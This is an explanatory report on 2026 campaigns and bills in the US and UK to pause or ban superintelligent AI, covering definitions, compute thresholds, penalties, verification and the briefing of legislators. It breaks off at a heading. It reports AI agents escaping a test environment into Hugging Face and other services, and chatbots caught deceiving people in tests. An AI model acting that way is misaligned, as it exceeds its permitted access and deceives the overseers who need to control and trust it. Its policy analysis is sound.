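# Lobbying legislators for a pause on advanced AI, and public opinion on halting it

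## What a pause on advanced AI means and who is asking for it

A pause on advanced AI is a temporary stop to the development of the most capable AI systems, which governments could order or developers could agree among themselves. Campaigners asked AI companies for a pause in 2023. By September 2026 they were asking legislators, and members of the British and American legislatures had introduced bills that went further and would ban superintelligence outright. People in this debate use "pause", "ban", "moratorium" and "kill switch" loosely, sometimes for the same thing, but the differences matter to companies partway through building a model and to legislators deciding what to sign.

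Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means, roughly, AI that would exceed human performance across most or all cognitive tasks, though the details are not settled. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the US non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI), defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas set a lower bar in the summary of their American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under their definition, a system qualifies if it matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK Parliament by the British campaign group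 ControlAI, instead covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A superb hacking system that was useless at everything else might therefore count as superintelligent under the British draft while failing the other two definitions' tests of general ability.

"Advanced AI" is the looser term, for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In March 2023, campaigners drew the line at GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Some objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) offered the amount of computation used in training as a good proxy. Legislators have since taken up that idea as a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a rule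 applies. The House version of the American bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), and lets a new cabinet secretary adjust it every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has estimated that training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations.

### What each request would do to one model

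Heron is a hypothetical model five months into a nine-month training run that will use well over 10²⁵ operations. Nobody outside the company developing it has access yet, and the company plans to have Heron design and test its own successor. For this example, each law below applies to Heron.

Regulation that only slows development lets the run continue. The developer may have to report what Heron can do, admit outside evaluators or wait for a licence, so Heron reaches customers later. The "pacing" that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in September 2026 has a similar aim, though no law required it. Andrea Miotti objected in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down still leads to superintelligence and does nothing about the threat of extinction. The objection holds only if the extra time brings no progress in controlling such systems, and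 advocates of slowing down hope that it will.

A pause stops the training run on the day it takes effect. Under the House bill, the developer could not train, modify or fine-tune Heron, as The Standard reported, and could not release it either. The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The run could then resume, even if no one had shown that systems like Heron are safe to build.

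Under a ban, whether Heron can go ahead depends on what it can do. ControlAI's draft would not stop the run merely for being large, though it would let the government require the supplier of the computing power to keep a register of who uses it and for what. The developer could be prosecuted for training that makes Heron materially better at breaking into computer systems, which the draft treats as a "precursor" skill, a step towards superintelligence. It could also be prosecuted over the plan for Heron's successor, because the draft makes largely autonomous AI research an offence in its own right. So a ban can be much narrower than a pause, leaving most AI development alone, but last indefinitely for whatever it covers.

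*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, in an emergency. This standby power would not affect Heron at other times. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important networks, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data-centre operators would have to install the shutdown equipment and rehearse using it beforehand. The amendment covers only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. Read literally, it would not cover an unreleased Heron that escaped during testing.

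Actual proposals mix these requests. Sanders and Casar put a ban, a pause and a regulator into one bill. Lord Hunt (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, used "prohibition", "pause" and "moratorium" for a single demand. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, signed a call for a prohibition and then described it, in a comment that Hardin quotes, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures first. He has a point, since a ban and a pause that both lift on proof of safety are the same policy. In practice, proposals differ in how hard the condition for lifting them is to meet. A pause that lasts until a new agency writes its rules could end in a year or two, but no one can say when scientists will agree that superintelligence is controllable.

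The loose vocabulary also makes support hard to count. Sobel has written of a coalition of more than 125 UK parliamentarians, but they called superintelligence a security threat and backed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, not a ban. Fewer have backed a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support one, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

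### Three public statements, 2023 to 2025

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, was the campaign's first widely noticed text. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Signatories included Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names a week later, and the institute had 27,565 by 5 May. The letter leaked before its embargo ended, and someone added people who had never signed to the early list.

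The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, and nobody paused. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) says Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. FLI had not expected six months to be enough for the reforms it wanted, and its FAQs presented the letter partly as a way to channel political will towards them.

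On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This time the company heads signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic beside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. There were more than 350 signatories at launch, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement did not call for a pause, a law or a deadline, which probably explains much of the breadth of its support. Campaigners have quoted it ever since, fairly, as the industry's admission of the risk,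 but it does not endorse any remedy. That November the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

FLI made a different demand on 22 October 2025, a date confirmed by Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. Neither the Statement nor its preamble specifies who would decide when scientists agree or how to measure public consent, so a legislator turning the text into law would have to define both.

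The list of names was deliberately broad. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* named the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the Statement, published a poll alongside it. The Statement's page has shown 71,390 signatures, while another FLI page has shown 134,015. Neither page dates its count, so the lower figure may be older.

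Governments were slow to respond. The White House was openly hostile to the idea behind the Statement, and its science director, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. In the UK, the minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

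### Why legislatures took it up in 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 gave campaigners concrete examples to cite. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It later admitted that the agents had also reached four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic then found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta acknowledged a similar case. But Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that left the models connected to the internet, and did not describe a deliberate escape.

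OpenAI also paused some of its own work, announcing in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. In late September it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. These pauses could be evidence that developers will stop when they need to, or that they have reason to be frightened. By 3 September, before the second pause, Sanders's office had complained that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour promises to halt if safety fell behind, according to MeriTalk.

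### The main campaigning bodies

ControlAI is the group most active in legislatures. Miotti, its founder and chief executive, previously worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The group wants each country to ban superintelligence domestically as a step towards an international agreement. It drafted the UK bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer and, by its own count in its *2025 Impact report*, briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year.

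FLI, founded in 2014, organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement. Its funding is the easiest to trace among these groups. The cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it a donation worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. FLI also funds others, including the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed this when it covered the Statement.

PauseAI is a network of volunteers that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It asks for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It relies more than the other groups on street protests and letters from constituents.

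The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent two decades on the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI. It concluded that a solution would not arrive in time and now argues for an international halt. Its past donors include Buterin and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares signed the 2023 letter while he was MIRI's executive director.

The AI Policy Institute is a US think tank that, unlike the other groups, mainly produces polls. It also advocates the kind of regulation it polls about. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, which Gary Marcus wrote with state representatives, cites its finding that 82% of voters support a federal agency to regulate AI.

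### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

At Westminster, a bill goes through the same stages in the House of Commons and the House of Lords. First reading introduces it without debate, and second reading is the debate on its principle. A committee then goes through it line by line, the whole House considers amendments at report stage, and third reading ends with the final vote. Once both Houses agree on the text, the monarch's assent makes it law.

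The government controls most of the Commons timetable. Private members' bills, which come from MPs or peers who are not ministers, share the remaining time, usually thirteen Fridays in a session. If a debate is still running when the House rises on a Friday afternoon, the bill drops down the queue, and a single MP can block an undebated bill by calling out "object", so a government that dislikes such a bill seldom needs to defeat it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* gives this shortage of time as the reason so few succeed. Members still introduce them because they draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced the ban as a private member's bill on 8 September 2026, with second reading scheduled for Friday 13 November. Mondaq judged it unlikely to get much further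 without government backing.

Sobel proposed his standby power by another route, as an amendment to a government bill. Such a bill already has parliamentary time, so the amendment's supporters can hope for a vote, but they still need a majority, usually against the government's own MPs. Sobel's cosponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords. According to Mondaq, the government rejected the idea.

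Any member of Congress can introduce a bill in their own chamber, whose leaders send it to a committee. Most bills die there, because the majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills get a hearing. A bill that survives needs a majority in the House and, for most legislation, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

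A 2025 case shows how much the second chamber matters. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, confusingly also called a moratorium, into a budget bill that passed the House by one vote. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

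Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. Both went to committees in a Republican-controlled Congress, where the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered them unlikely to pass. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

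## What the proposed laws would do

A law that can halt AI development has to specify which systems it covers, what triggers a halt, who decides, what must stop, what ends the halt, and what happens to violators and to developers abroad. In 2026, legislators in Washington and Westminster put forward three texts that differ considerably on these points.

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, changed between its announcement on 3 September and its introduction three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, at first called it "forthcoming", and the sponsors released a summary but no bill text. MeriTalk wrongly gave 3 September as the date of introduction, and coverage from that week has an outdated definition of superintelligence.

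The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill first appeared as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the version Sobel presented to Parliament may differ in detail. The third text, NC12, is Sobel's March 2026 amendment to a government cyber security bill.

| | US bill | UK bill (ControlAI's draft) | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Superintelligence; models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more; models with "precursor" capabilities | Superintelligence; four precursor skills; automated AI research; suppliers of computing power | Data centres, and AI systems that many people in the UK or essential services use |
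| Trigger | Enactment | Three months after royal assent; for individual orders, a minister's reasonable belief that there is a risk | A network breach or failure linked to AI that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The courts for offences, the Home Secretary for orders | A minister, who reports to Parliament within seven days |
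| What must stop | Building or deploying superintelligence; for now, all development of advanced AI | Work towards superintelligence; any activity that an order names | The data centre or AI system in question |
| What ends it | For the pause, a staffed department with rules in place; for the ban, repeal | For the ban, repeal; emergency directions last six months and are renewable | The end of the emergency |
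| Violators and other countries | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of companies; treaty talks and export controls | Up to life in prison, fines of up to 10% of turnover; a duty to seek a treaty | Duties on data-centre operators to install and rehearse shutdown equipment; domestic only |

### Which systems the texts cover

In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios. AGI usually means AI that roughly equals people at most intellectual work, so the first definition would arguably have outlawed Astra. By 23 September the sponsors had raised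 the threshold to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. They also widened the second test to cover AI able to destroy humanity as well as AI able to disempower it.

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that federal documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill has its own definition of superintelligence, so the change would not confuse a court, but it might confuse a voter who hears that Congress wants to ban superintelligence.

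The American bill also covers systems short of superintelligence that have "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Accounts differ on what would happen to a model with one of these characteristics. Roll Call reports a ban on such systems, while Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes self-modification as a warning sign that the proposed department would monitor. According to the sponsors' own summary, the department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could keep a model after removing the capability. The difference matters because researchers have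 already caught chatbots deceiving people in tests, so a flat ban on models that can deceive would reach products in everyday use.

The British definition is instead based on a system's ability to neutralise or evade the authorities that protect the state. This ties the definition to something governments already know how to assess. But it also makes superintelligence relative to Britain's defences, so the same model could qualify one year and not the next because the police and intelligence agencies had improved.

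The draft then names four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can use it "independently", meaning that humans are involved only nominally or to carry out the system's instructions. By this definition, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pretty clearly had the first skill, but a chatbot that helps a human hacker does not.

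Both bills also single out AI that does AI research. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. In ControlAI's draft, the offence of automated research depends on "material autonomy", which means that a system materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. A company could still use AI to write research code if its staff approved the aims and methods before each stage. The clause also covers specialised chips, so a British chip designer could be prosecuted for letting an AI system direct the design of processors for training AI.

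### The compute threshold

Only the American bill has a number in it. A standard rule of thumb gives the operations needed to train a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust itself afterwards.

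A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

Meta has published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. It trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵, including GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and xAI's Grok 3. Many of Epoch's figures are estimates, since most leading companies no longer publish the size of their models.

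The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it imposes extra reporting and testing duties, while the American bill would impose a halt. Which models exceed the threshold therefore matters much more in the American bill. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A pause at 10²⁵ would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama on most benchmarks.

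This gap tends to widen. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the link between computation and risk is too unstable to base rules on.

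The House bill does let the new secretary adjust the threshold every year. But to keep it at the same level of capability, the secretary would have to cut it by almost two-thirds each year, to about 4 × 10²³ operations after three years. A training run of that size takes roughly 300,000 hours on an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, or about $600,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Start-ups and well-funded university groups can afford that. Lowering the threshold would therefore bring in thousands of developers who are nowhere near the frontier, while leaving it fixed would miss more and more of the systems it was meant to catch.

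Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, seem to offer the better defence. They recommend computation as a first filter because regulators can measure it before a model exists and most small developers fall below the threshold. They would then use closer examination to decide what is dangerous. On that view, 10²⁵ makes sense as a trigger for the charters and model reviews that the bill would bring in later, but less sense as the sole test for the pause, which would stop work on a two-year-old Llama model as firmly as on the world's most capable system.

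### Who decides and what has to stop

The American pause starts at once, as Stan reports, and applies to every developer above the threshold. No official has to find that anything is dangerous first. This is the pause's main attraction for supporters, because an agency that must first prove danger can lose years in court. It also means that nobody considers models individually, such as one that a hospital group is adapting to read scans.

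Once the department is running, developers would have to submit plans before starting to build and obtain approval before releasing anything to the public, Roll Call reports. A company would also need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. In addition to the bill's ban and pause, the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

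ControlAI's draft gives most decisions to the Home Secretary, who runs policing and domestic security, rather than to the technology minister. The Home Secretary could issue two kinds of order. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone is breaking the law or is likely to, and that the activity risks contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction doesn't require a breach, but the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that a precursor skill in an AI system is at or near a level that poses a material risk to national security, and must consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Each direction lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it only after reviewing it and giving Parliament written reasons. The draft sets no equivalent cap on suspension notices, which last for as long as the Home Secretary specifies.

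Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models, and could bar the company from watching the test or keeping the results. The secrecy is presumably meant to prevent developers from training models to pass the tests.

NC12 is at the other end of the range because it applies only after an AI system has contributed to a breach or failure. The most similar American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Firms would also have to build the technical means to do this and report incidents.

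Ministers may not need the powers in NC12. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already allows emergency regulations, and the cyber security bill that Sobel wanted to amend gives ministers powers to direct regulated companies on national security grounds. But existing law lacks NC12's requirements to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. Legal powers are of little use if a data centre operator has no tested way to cut off one customer's AI system without also cutting off a hospital's records. The government could adopt those requirements without the rest of NC12.

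### Punishments

Under the American bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside any company, who recklessly violate the law. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently ends its business. They could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation.

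The British draft is harsher on individuals, with a maximum sentence of life in prison for work towards superintelligence or for automated AI research. A company can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which is the same ceiling as in the Online Safety Act 2023. It can also be fined daily while the offence continues. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the model, training data, code and hardware, and have them destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence.

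Liability also extends to more junior staff than it does under the American bill. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence counts as having committed it. To avoid liability, a junior engineer must show that they did not intend to take part, had no reasonable way of knowing they were doing so, and took every reasonable step to avoid it. Judges would consider seniority only when setting the sentence. The draft provides for whistleblower protection and reduced liability for people who report accidents, but ministers would have six months after royal assent to write both schemes, while the offences would come into force after three.

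ControlAI's draft bill requires developers to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering hacking material out of training data, and section 13(9) makes it an offence not to. But the penalty clause refers to section 13(7), which is about a duty of the minister. Read literally, the draft has no penalty for a developer who ignores the precautions. A committee could easily correct this drafting error if the bill reached that stage.

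### Recognising a capability before it exists

A ban on developing superintelligence has to work before anyone has built one, but developers often do not know what a model can do until training is over, and sometimes learn more months later, when users connect it to new tools. By the time a prosecutor could prove that a system exceeded human performance in most domains, or could overpower the army, the ban would have failed.

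The British bill addresses this problem by punishing steps toward superintelligence. It would make it an offence to proceed with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing superintelligence, and it presumes a substantial risk wherever someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. The precedent is nuclear law, which controls enriched uranium before any explosion occurs. Testers can already measure precursor skills by giving a model a simulated network and recording how far it gets.

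ControlAI's bill is broader than its definition of superintelligence suggests, because the skills in question have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium does. A model that is better at finding faults in software is also better at both repairing and exploiting them. The draft counts an improvement as material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase, and almost every new coding model would meet that test. Its developer would then face a presumption of substantial risk at any trial. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead unreasonably, so the bill would not amount to a ban on coding models.

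OpenAI has proposed a single yardstick. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends limits on capability based mainly on perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, it improves fairly smoothly as models grow, and companies can track it during training, which answers part of the objection. But a score for general prediction does not show whether a model can break into a bank. Two companies' scores are comparable only if both use the same test text and either split it into tokens the same way or correct for the difference.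 OpenAI concedes that interpreting such standards will take judgement, and as a developer it has an interest in which measure regulators choose.

Regulators can probably recognise precursors in advance, but probably not superintelligence itself. If so, the precursor clauses would account for nearly all of the practical effect of both bills, and legislators should judge the bills mainly by how much those clauses would burden ordinary developers.

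### Whether the pause would ever end

The American pause would end once the department is "fully staffed," which would require Congress to fund it and the Senate to confirm its head. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by blocking the funding or the confirmation, without a vote on whether the pause should continue.

The Senate has left a new agency without a confirmed director before. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Republican senators, who wanted to change its structure, declined to confirm any director. President Obama installed one without the Senate's consent in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2013. Few federal agencies are "fully staffed" in a strict sense, and companies could expect years of litigation over whether the department had met that condition.

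A president who disliked the pause could instead abuse the condition to end it, by appointing a friendly secretary, hiring quickly and issuing rules that require very little. This would satisfy the letter of the law without making anything safer. Because the Trump administration opposes a pause, this looks like the likelier failure while it is in office.

Supporters can reply that some of the world's richest companies would have strong reasons to press Congress to fund the department and confirm its head. This is one advantage of tying the end of a pause to an institution rather than to a scientific consensus, which lobbying can't create. Congress could also fix the clause fairly easily by setting a date on which the pause lapses unless both chambers renew it, or by letting existing agencies license individual models in the meantime.

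The ban in ControlAI's bill has no expiry date and no safety test that a developer could pass. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they intended some benefit or followed a voluntary safety code. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public agreed. ControlAI could answer that any later Parliament can repeal an Act, and that Parliament should make a decision of this size. That answer is sound for Britain, where a government with a majority can usually change the law within a year. In the United States, however, repealing a permanent ban would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

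### Other countries, and how anyone would check

Neither bill can bind a foreign developer. The British draft makes an act an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in the UK. If Heron's developer trained it in Texas and a research team in London directed the work, the London team could be liable. If the company moved that team to Texas as well, nobody would be liable under the draft.

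The sponsors of both bills treat domestic law as a first step. The American bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements and use export controls to hold other countries back. The British draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, convene or co-convene a meeting of ministers every six months, and report to Parliament each year on progress. A court could perhaps enforce the requirement to hold meetings, but it could not order other governments to agree to a prohibition.

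Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Sanders responds by citing the arms treaties of the Cold War. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Ronald Reagan understood he had to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev. Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to check than counting missiles, because the treaty would have to limit computation, which leaves little visible trace, and research, which leaves even less.

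*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the most detailed attempt to solve this. It drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Since neither side would trust the other's word, governments would track AI chips and place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

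A limit of 16 chips would keep a cheat who stayed under it from getting far. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. About 2,900 such chips could reach the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ in 100 days. They would fit in an ordinary warehouse and draw around four megawatts, no more than many factories use. Satellites can find the giant data centres where companies train their most capable models, but they would struggle to find that warehouse. Verification therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, and millions have already been sold without a register.

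Very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, which makes new production easier to control. Existing chips are harder to control, though they wear out and become outdated. Smuggling is also a problem, as it has been under the American export controls on China since 2022. The treaty's restrictions on research are weaker still, because a dozen people can improve an algorithm without special equipment. To enforce these restrictions, Scher and colleagues would rely on legal prohibitions and several overlapping forms of monitoring. They accept that advances in AI could undermine the scheme and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

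The sceptics are right that nobody could verify a treaty of this kind perfectly. Imperfect verification could still be enough if a cheater could gain only a small head start in secret, which may be the case if frontier training still takes tens of thousands of chips. This argument gets weaker each year as training becomes more efficient. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections of declared sites would at least give both governments practice.

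### Where the three texts stand

The British government has rejected both the ban and the shutdown power. On the day Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

The government's stated reasons for rejecting a ban are thin. Ministers have called a ban the wrong approach and superintelligence uncertain. They have also said for some time that existing regulators should govern most AI at the point of use, so that the medical regulator deals with medical AI and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This is sensible for most products, but it does not cover the case that worries campaigners most, a model that causes harm during testing, before anyone uses it. OpenAI's agents caused such harm in July 2026. The "targeted" measures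 may be meant to fill this gap, but the government has not published any.

Even if Sobel's bill had passed the second reading listed for 13 November, it would still have needed a Commons resolution authorising public spending on the inspectors, registers and international programme it would create. Only a minister can move that resolution, and a government that does not want a private member's bill can decline to do so.

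S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 were still in congressional committees in early November, Tom's Guide noted. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the bills, but not everyone who shares the sponsors' fears had done so. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Sanders and Casar have said that a ban should be a priority for Democrats whenever they control both chambers. If they reintroduce the bill after it lapses in January 2027, they could add an end date to the pause.

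## How campaigners brief legislators

In a briefing, an advocate meets a legislator or staff member to explain an issue, and usually ends with a request. ControlAI had been giving these briefings in the UK for about two years when Sobel introduced its bill. Leticia García Martínez, who leads that work, has described it in two long posts, which makes ControlAI's method the best documented in this field. Most of what follows about the method therefore comes from someone who uses it and believes in it.

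### What legislators know beforehand

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. Their offices could not supply the knowledge they lacked, because an MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

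Several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that companies still concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, wrote that assessment, and they declare the conflict of interest.

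American offices are bigger but not always better informed. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) quotes Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington and writes online as Mass_Driver. In April 2025, the director of a congressional district office asked Green-Lowe for material explaining what a data centre is.

### From first email to draft bill

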